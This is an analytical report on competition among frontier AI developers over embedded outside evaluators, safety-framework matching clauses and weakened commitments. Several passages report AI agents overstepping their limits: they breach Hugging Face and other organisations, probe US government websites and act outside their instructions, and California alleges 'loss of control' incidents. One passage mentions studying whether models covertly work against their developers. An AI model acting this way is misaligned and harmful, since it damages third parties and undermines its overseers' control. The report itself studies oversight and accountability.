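Other heads of AI companies also responded quickly. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier developer to embed evaluators. The letter links to X posts in which Amodei and four other executives had supported the idea. Each post's identification number includes the time it was posted, so the links show how long each executive took to respond. The table also shows which companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

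| Company | Executive | Time after Amodei's post | Signed the accord | Announced embedded evaluators by end of November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | – | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 1 hour | Yes | No sign of any |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 9 hours | Yes (Google) | No sign of any |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | 30 hours | No | No sign of any |
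| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No post linked | Yes | No sign of any |

Altman's reply is unusually good evidence that one developer influenced another, because his promise came two and a half hours after Amodei's and very little else could have prompted it. OpenAI's first safety framework came three months after Anthropic's, so there was plenty of time for something else to have prompted that. However, the two companies and Google had been discussing a joint standards body since July, so Altman may have known what Amodei was going to propose.

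The promise was also made too quickly to have involved much planning. Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access", and his staff then had to work out what that meant.

### Evaluators who were already inside

Anthropic didn't invent the practice of admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. METR lists a March 2023 partnership on GPT-4 and Claude in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

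Access had already deepened by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, then decided which of it METR could publish.

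OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before Amodei made his pledge. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that they couldn't take away. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and not to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

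OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR published the findings on 26 August. Five days later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent METR review of its own recent incidents.

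So Anthropic may have been following OpenAI in August, and OpenAI then followed Anthropic two weeks later. Alternatively, both companies may have turned to METR because each had incidents to explain and few other organisations could investigate them. Amodei's pledge was new mainly in promising evaluators deeper access and in having them there routinely, not just after something had gone wrong.

### What Anthropic delivered

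Anthropic took its first step six days after the pledge. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

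The more substantial step came on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how the company designs its models).

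Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

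Anthropic didn't offer all of this at first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, one day before Anthropic announced the deal. The terms therefore probably resulted partly from METR's bargaining, not only from Amodei's pledge.

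### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise and about a month after Anthropic let METR in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.
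- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will help monitor and debug training.

| Evaluator | People and length | Access to staff | Access to internal messages | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, length not stated | Staff may share as with a colleague | Tools on a par with risk teams; messaging not specified | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
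| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only if OpenAI knows | No Slack | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some of what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Not specified | No Slack | Yes, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No Slack | Yes, after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
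| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No Slack | Will publish some findings |

Slack is the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use to talk to each other.

METR's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI make the most useful comparison because the evaluator is the same. METR can look broadly at risks, incidents and company practices at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. METR can choose its priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR's skills and reputation can't explain the difference in scope, although its staff may have bargained differently with each company.

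Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is just as frank about the pilot's limits and calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. It will test at least one internal-only model, but the agreement bars it from publishing those results.

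Apollo's main restriction is that it can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that it may still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

### Measured against the open letter

The signatories of the September letter set five minimum conditions. They wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies, come from several organisations with different expertise, be open about their methods and access, be protected from retaliation, and have access equivalent to that of "highly privileged employees".

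Anthropic comes closer on access, but doesn't fully meet the condition. The signatories allowed exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. It tries to share such details, after internal approval, when it thinks the matter is important enough.

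OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators, with four organisations working on different questions, while Anthropic has given employee-like access to one. OpenAI also meets a part of the openness condition that Anthropic's announcement doesn't clearly address, the letter's call for direct communication with company boards. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints there directly.

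Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes independence a problem. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* adds that METR depends on donors and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transluce is taking money from OpenAI only for computing costs, equipment and workspace.

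Accenture and Goodfire are harder to regard as independent. The signatories accept some payment, but they rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. Whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much other work it does with Anthropic. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

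Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter asking for privileged access. Eight weeks later, his organisation accepted much less access in a pilot with OpenAI. The two decisions may be consistent, since Transluce describes the pilot as a first step and expects broader access in early 2027. But the pilot shows that evaluators have little power to enforce their conditions when the developer can choose someone else.

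Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see, and the regulator can penalise it for what they find.

### Did OpenAI break Altman's promise?

Several AI safety researchers worry that OpenAI's new safety program won't be enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told a reporter that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that interviews matter because staff can point out what evaluators have missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't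 be enough*.

thezvi has a more basic objection, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with the Hugging Face breach as its example. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, criticises the company for setting different terms for each assessor and keeping the final say on much of what they can investigate.

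OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that mattered most for testing key safety claims. Anthropic had also acknowledged in September that there were no standards. The lack of standards explains why the first programmes differ, but not why OpenAI's access is so far below what Altman promised. Transluce, a partner in the programme, agrees with the critics that the access isn't employee-like.

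The argument became more heated because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

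Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was being negotiated, given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer. This is first-hand evidence that people inside the company had noticed the gap between the promise and the practice, though it comes from someone who had just lost his job there.

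The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were justified. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about who can share what, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for enforcing them. But even if all three employees broke a rule, their dismissals could discourage others from speaking freely. The approved list and the confirmation requirement also leave a cautious employee with few ways to talk to an evaluator without OpenAI finding out.

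### What else could have moved OpenAI

Amodei's pledge wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI that autumn:

- **The Hugging Face breach** gave OpenAI a strong reason to reassure the public, with or without a rival's example. It helps explain why the company let in investigators over the summer. It doesn't explain why Altman made his promise within hours of Amodei's, more than seven weeks after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.
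- **The White House accord** came 17 days after Altman's promise, so it can't have caused the promise, but it may well have influenced the programme. The six signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its assessments as support for that commitment, and thezvi notes that it didn't mention Altman's.
- **California's lawsuit** accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state sued in the same week that OpenAI announced the programme. Transluce had dated its own announcement the previous Friday, so the lawsuit probably came too late to affect the terms, unless OpenAI saw it coming.
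- **The prospect of new laws** gave every developer a reason to show that voluntary oversight could work. Companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, which could appeal to legislators who were considering stricter rules.

OpenAI gave independent assessors limited access, which satisfies the accord's general pledge to work with evaluators but falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. ITPro reads OpenAI's reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure forced it to act. That goes a little far, because a company can mention a commitment it already wanted to keep.

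The accord can't be the whole explanation either. Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI also signed it, and none seems to have announced a comparable programme in the following two months. Public support from a company's head wasn't enough by itself, since Musk and Hassabis had also backed the idea. OpenAI, unlike these companies, had explicitly promised to match Anthropic and had the most notorious breach of the year. With only one such company, we can't tell how much the promise and the breach each contributed.

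The evidence for a race to the top is therefore stronger for the promise to admit outside evaluators than for its terms. OpenAI had a month to study Anthropic's deal with METR before announcing its own, and METR was available to both companies. If matching Anthropic had been its main concern, OpenAI could have copied the access and publication rights almost directly, but it chose more restrictive ones. Criticism might still lead it to loosen them in later phases.

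Reuters reported that both companies worried evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it removes one way for safety practices to spread.

### A summer of disclosures

Developers also seemed to follow one another in disclosing incidents in which their AI agents acted outside their instructions. ITPro describes a wave of such admissions after the Hugging Face breach. These disclosures could be a sign that openness was spreading, but only if the companies could have kept the incidents private.

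Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. Because Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, OpenAI could choose only how much detail to give.

Anthropic's first disclosure was more clearly voluntary. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, and press coverage followed the next day. In its August account, Anthropic blamed both weak operational security and problems in how its models reasoned and pursued narrow tasks. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, Reuters reported.

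The timing still suggests that OpenAI's breach influenced Anthropic's disclosure. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents was about three months old, but the company either didn't find it or didn't publish it until two weeks after the Hugging Face news. That news gave every developer a reason to search its own records. It also made disclosure less damaging, since a company that came forward in late July would no longer be the only one known to have had a rogue agent.

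OpenAI came forward again in late September, disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. It was already under intense scrutiny by then and may have expected the incident to become public anyway.

It is less clear whether Meta and Google issued their statements before or after press reports. The order matters because a statement that confirms a newspaper's story is much weaker evidence of openness than one issued before anyone asks. ITPro reports that misconfigurations by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' security, led to incidents at Meta, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

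Legal requirements may partly explain even voluntary public disclosures. California requires large developers to report some safety incidents to the state, and a company that must tell officials has less to lose by also telling the public. To measure whether openness spreads, a researcher would need data on the incidents that companies did not disclose publicly as well as the ones they did.

Embedded evaluators could provide some of that evidence. Anthropic has agreed to let METR publish on Anthropic's incidents without the company's approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will "openly describe" the limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell how thorough the investigation was. At OpenAI, METR may find bad behaviour in the one training run it is examining, but the first phase doesn't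 include a general review of incidents.

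## Does the pressure to match also lower standards?

A developer that watches its rivals closely may copy a safeguard that one of them adds, as OpenAI partly did with embedded evaluators. It may also drop a safeguard when it sees a rival do so. Companies in other industries have copied bad practices, such as backdated stock options, as readily as good ones.

### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the same pressure can raise or lower standards. Two developers each decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Adopting it brings a benefit $b$, such as fewer incidents, at a cost $c$. If only one developer adopts it, business worth $s$ shifts to the other, whose product is cheaper or less restrictive. But the developer without the safeguard also suffers a penalty $p$ for lagging behind, such as bad press or lost recruits.

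The table gives one developer's payoffs when $b=1$, $c=2$ and $s=1$.

| This developer | Its rival | Payoff | With $p=3$ | With $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Adopts | $b-c$ | −1 | −1 |
| Adopts | Refuses | $b-c-s$ | −2 | −2 |
| Refuses | Adopts | $s-p$ | −2 | 0 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3, each developer does best by doing whatever the other does. If the rival adopts, adopting costs 1 and refusing costs 2. If the rival refuses, adopting costs 2 and refusing costs nothing. With a penalty of 1, refusing is better in both cases, so neither adopts. In general, a developer follows a rival that has adopted only if:

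$$b-c > s-p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > c+s-b$$

With these numbers, the penalty has to be above 2.

Even a penalty of 3 doesn't guarantee that anyone adopts. The penalty applies only to a developer that is behind its rival, so if both refuse, neither incurs it. If a developer estimates that its rival will adopt with probability $q$, adopting is worth $q-2$ on average and refusing is worth $-2q$, so it should adopt only if $q$ is above two thirds. Anything that makes rivals' safeguards harder to see, or their promises harder to believe, makes adoption less likely.

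A rise in one developer's costs can also lead both to drop a safeguard. Suppose both have adopted it, and then the first developer's cost rises from 2 to 4 because its models now need much stronger security. Its payoff would be −3 if it kept the safeguard and −2 if it didn't, so it drops the safeguard. The second developer's costs haven't changed, but it is now the only adopter, with a payoff of −2, and can get 0 by dropping the safeguard too.

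Both developers would also prefer that neither adopt the safeguard, because $b$ is smaller than $c$. Pressure to match can keep a safeguard in place once it exists, but in this example it gives neither developer a reason to go first. That reason has to come from somewhere else, such as a law or the convictions of the people in charge. The game also leaves out everyone who would suffer if an unsafe model caused a disaster, and they might gain far more from the safeguard than the developers give up to adopt it.

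With more than two developers, it matters who watches whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated this in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022). The simulated developers choose between taking precautions and cutting corners, which is faster but risks a disaster, and they tend to imitate others who are doing better. When all the developers had similar numbers of connections, cutting corners often won even where everyone would have been better off with precautions. This conflict was much weaker when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could then influence the whole group by concentrating on a few members.

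Frontier AI looks more like the second kind of network, since nearly everyone watches the same few leaders. That is encouraging if the leaders are careful. But the simulated developers copy successful ones regardless of why they succeeded, so a leader that did well after dropping a safeguard could be just as influential as a careful one. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and contains no data on how real companies behave.

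### What developers promise to do about their rivals

Several developers' safety frameworks include matching clauses, which allow or require the developer to raise or lower its safeguards according to what rivals do. Williams and Freund trace the early versions of Anthropic's clause, and Zhu records those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | If this happens | The developer |
|---|---|---|
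| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe | Might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards |
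| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It is deciding whether to deploy a model | May consider how much risk the model adds to that from competitors' models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or has lost its lead |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | Will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
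| Anthropic, February 2026 | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

Until 2026, these clauses only permitted companies to do less. The companies added them in the same order as they had published their first frameworks. Anthropic was first, OpenAI followed six months after Anthropic broadened its clause, and Google DeepMind followed five months after OpenAI. The later companies may have copied the earlier ones, or all three may have taken the idea from METR, which recommended in 2023 that frameworks include such a clause.

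OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to lower its safeguards quietly, although OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

The three promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would all raise its safeguards, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two designs give similar results when everyone knows what rivals are doing, but when nobody is sure, the new one leaves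 weaker safeguards in place than the old one did.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. The second promise is especially hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. If there were five, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

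The first two promises also apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Neither promise requires Anthropic to delay anything if it is in a close race and even one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 partly addresses this gap with a new sentence, in which the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the promises don't cover.

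The third promise is the closest thing in any framework to a written race to the top, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy it. It covers ordinary safeguards, so it can apply before an extremely powerful model exists. If OpenAI built a better filter against biological misuse, Anthropic would have to try to match it only if it had strong evidence that the filter was significantly better and could match it at a similar cost. Such evidence would often be hard to get because companies reveal little about how their filters work.

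Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the original idea in 2023 and later led this revision at Anthropic, thought these promises could do little good or harm as written, because it is so hard to know what competitors are doing. He saw them more as a signal of what Anthropic intends.

### Why Anthropic dropped its implied pause

The February 2026 revision attracted most attention for removing a public promise. Williams and Freund recall that Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without safeguards that made the risks acceptable. Readers understood this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

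The promise to pause had been weakening for some time. In its first policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. Zhu found that in October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't implement its level 3 safeguards immediately. Anthropic didn't mention the change in its account of the revision. Some specific promises survived until 2026, including promises to delete a model's weights in some circumstances and to pause training a model at least as capable as one that already needed level 3 security until that security was in place.

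Anthropic justifies the 2026 change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result for everyone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

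In terms of the game, Anthropic is claiming that a lone adopter loses a lot of business and that a rival loses little by refusing. But it was acting on a prediction, since it also said this situation had not yet arisen. It didn't lower the safeguards it already had. It mainly gave up future ones, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which it now only recommends for the whole industry.

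Karnofsky's argument is more about the old policy's effects inside Anthropic. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, which would have badly hurt the company. This put pressure on the people assessing the risk to find that no model had crossed one. Karnofsky didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

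He also thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The level 3 safeguards were achievable, and the policy got many busy teams to cooperate on building them. The requirement to protect model weights from the best-funded governments produced little urgency because it could not be met in the couple of years that Anthropic might have had. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else. He expected rivals to treat the pause as an opportunity to recruit and raise money, because the evidence of danger was so ambiguous.

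The argument about pressure is persuasive, but Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have been difficult in February 2026, when few organisations had the necessary access and expertise, but easier after METR moved in that October.

### The case against the change

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause. They thought the change made the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a well-known promise. A pause would also have been a believable warning, since companies don't stop work lightly. A report in which the company concludes that the risks are too high, then explains why it is going ahead anyway, would cause less alarm.

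They also argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. If only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, they say, Anthropic should be doing more to bring it about. They also fault the company for removing radiological and nuclear risks, and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

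Williams and Freund eventually came to see the revision more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They considered it better for the company to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They also worried that if Anthropic wanted to use the old escape clause, it would have an incentive to argue that it was adding only a little to the overall risk, even when that wasn't true.

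Harsher critics objected to the broken promise itself. Some people had joined or supported Anthropic because they believed it had bound itself to stop, and its staff had often encouraged that belief. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression, though he points out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Even some of these critics agreed that the old commitments were unworkable, but they wanted people to give less weight to Anthropic's future promises.

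The change may have weakened other developers' safeguards, depending on whether they had believed Anthropic would pause. In the game, a promise helps because it raises a rival's estimate of $q$, the chance that the other side will adopt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost a reason to prepare for a pause of their own if they had expected Anthropic to pause, but they lost very little if they had always doubted it, as Williams and Freund did. No public evidence shows which they believed. But a company that withdraws a promise before it becomes expensive to keep will find it harder to reassure its rivals with its next promise.

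### Three quarters of traced changes weakened something

Anthropic wasn't alone in loosening its framework. Zhu compared the older and newer versions in twelve revisions by seven developers and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment in the older version. "Relocated" means that the commitment survived only in another document or as a recommendation. A change counted if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company.

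Of 306 such changes, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so Anthropic's large revisions don't explain the result.

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, for example, used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. The newer version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which gives outsiders much less to check. OpenAI dropped its promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and kept only a clause that lets it decide whether to use outside evaluators.

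The 75% figure can mislead because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If we include these, weakenings make up about 48% of all changes. We can't tell from either percentage whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because Zhu gives every change the same weight. Dropping a promise to pause would count the same as dropping a promise to hold a meeting.

Zhu's coding rules also make a finding of weakening slightly more likely. When a company strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu counted the whole commitment as weakened. Excluding these 54 cases lowers the share to 70%.

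A more serious limitation is that no second person coded the documents independently. A Claude model made the first pass over 710 commitments, and Zhu, who had written the rules and already had a hypothesis, then checked 244 of them individually. Three repeat runs by the same model gave very similar results. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty and found weakening shares of 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's own codes. This suggests that the general direction is right but the exact figure may be somewhat high. However, all of these models come from the same family and could share the same mistakes, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies under study.

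Developers' own accounts of what changed make weakenings harder to spot. Zhu found that, by a strict standard, these accounts didn't identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If an account gets credit for vaguely mentioning the kind of commitment that changed, the gap nearly disappears (33% and 30%). So companies usually hinted that they had loosened something, but often didn't say what. Because people can't criticise changes they haven't noticed, this has the same effect in the game as a smaller penalty for lagging.

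None of this shows that competition caused the weakening. Companies may have found that early promises were impractical, or replaced detailed rules with more general ones as they learned how hard the tests were to interpret. Lawyers may also have pushed for vaguer voluntary promises, which are safer for a company once regulators can hold it to what it has published. But California's law can't be the main explanation, because the share of weakenings was 78% before it took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards.

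### Did rivals copy Anthropic's loosening?

Williams and Freund feared other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Karnofsky also expected the revision to influence others, but hoped they would make similar changes and publish risk reports and safety goals as Anthropic had.

Four other developers revised their frameworks after Anthropic published its revision on 24 February 2026 and before Zhu completed the collection that September. Microsoft's latest revision came out on 1 February, so it doesn't count. The table uses Zhu's data.

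| Developer | Date of revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakenings as a share of traced changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |
| Naver | 7 July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |

Together, these revisions weakened 52 of 89 traced commitments, or 58%. The six revisions that companies other than Anthropic made before 24 February weakened 75 of 100. Anthropic's rivals therefore weakened a smaller share of their traced commitments after its revision than before it, the opposite of what we'd expect if they had rushed to copy it.

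The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different companies. Only Google DeepMind and xAI appear in both. Google DeepMind's share of weakenings fell from 74% to 38%, while xAI's rose from 59% to 71%. If Anthropic's example had a strong effect on every company, both shares should have moved in the same direction.

The other seven developers with frameworks published no new version in this period. OpenAI issued a separate governance document in May but did not change its main framework. The lack of new versions is also evidence against rapid copying, although a company can relax its practice without changing its written policy.

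Counting changes could still miss the most important one. Meta's revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but it also changed the rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is close to what Williams and Freund feared, and it came six weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

Meta probably wasn't responding to Anthropic, though. Six weeks is a short time for a large company to rewrite a document of more than 40 pages. The new rule also resembles those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had for years allowed the release of a dangerous model once its safeguards were good enough. Meta may have been moving towards this usual industry rule, which was looser than its old one. It still says it won't deploy such a model unless it has strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

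The changes at xAI are also more likely to have come from the EU than from Anthropic. In June xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with general criteria for accepting "systemic risk". That is the EU's term, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Naver's revision is harder to judge because only a summary of its first framework is publicly available in English.

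A better test would count only promises to stop development. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. If someone repeated that count and found that several of the other seven had dropped those conditions since February 2026, the fear would look much better founded.

Anthropic has both weakened and strengthened its commitments since then. Its first revision after February weakened four commitments and added one. By July, it had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the right to approve outside reviewers and to request a review. But it now promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as it had previously promised.

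### Less time for testing

A developer can also fall behind on safety by testing its models more quickly, even if it doesn't weaken any promise. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its recent models, after allowing months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competition and the pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

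In an earlier case, the Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI staff had felt pressure to rush GPT-4o's safety tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

These reports are evidence that commercial pressure shortened testing at OpenAI. They don't show that OpenAI was copying a rival's shorter tests, which it would have had trouble observing. It could have felt the same pressure even if every rival had tested for months, as long as one of them was about to release a better model. Shorter tests aren't always worse, since an automated test can cover more cases in a day than people could in a month. But some dangers take time to find, especially when testers have to work out how to bring out a model's full abilities.

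Some developers also promise less frequent testing than they once did. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment every three months. In October 2024, the company changed this to six months, saying the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thoroughness. In 2026 it dropped a rule requiring a new assessment when a model had used about four times as much effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. It partly replaced that rule with risk reports every three to six months. Naver dropped its goal of evaluating its systems every quarter and now assesses them before and after launch. Neither company cited competition, and Anthropic's explanation for the 2024 change is reasonable.

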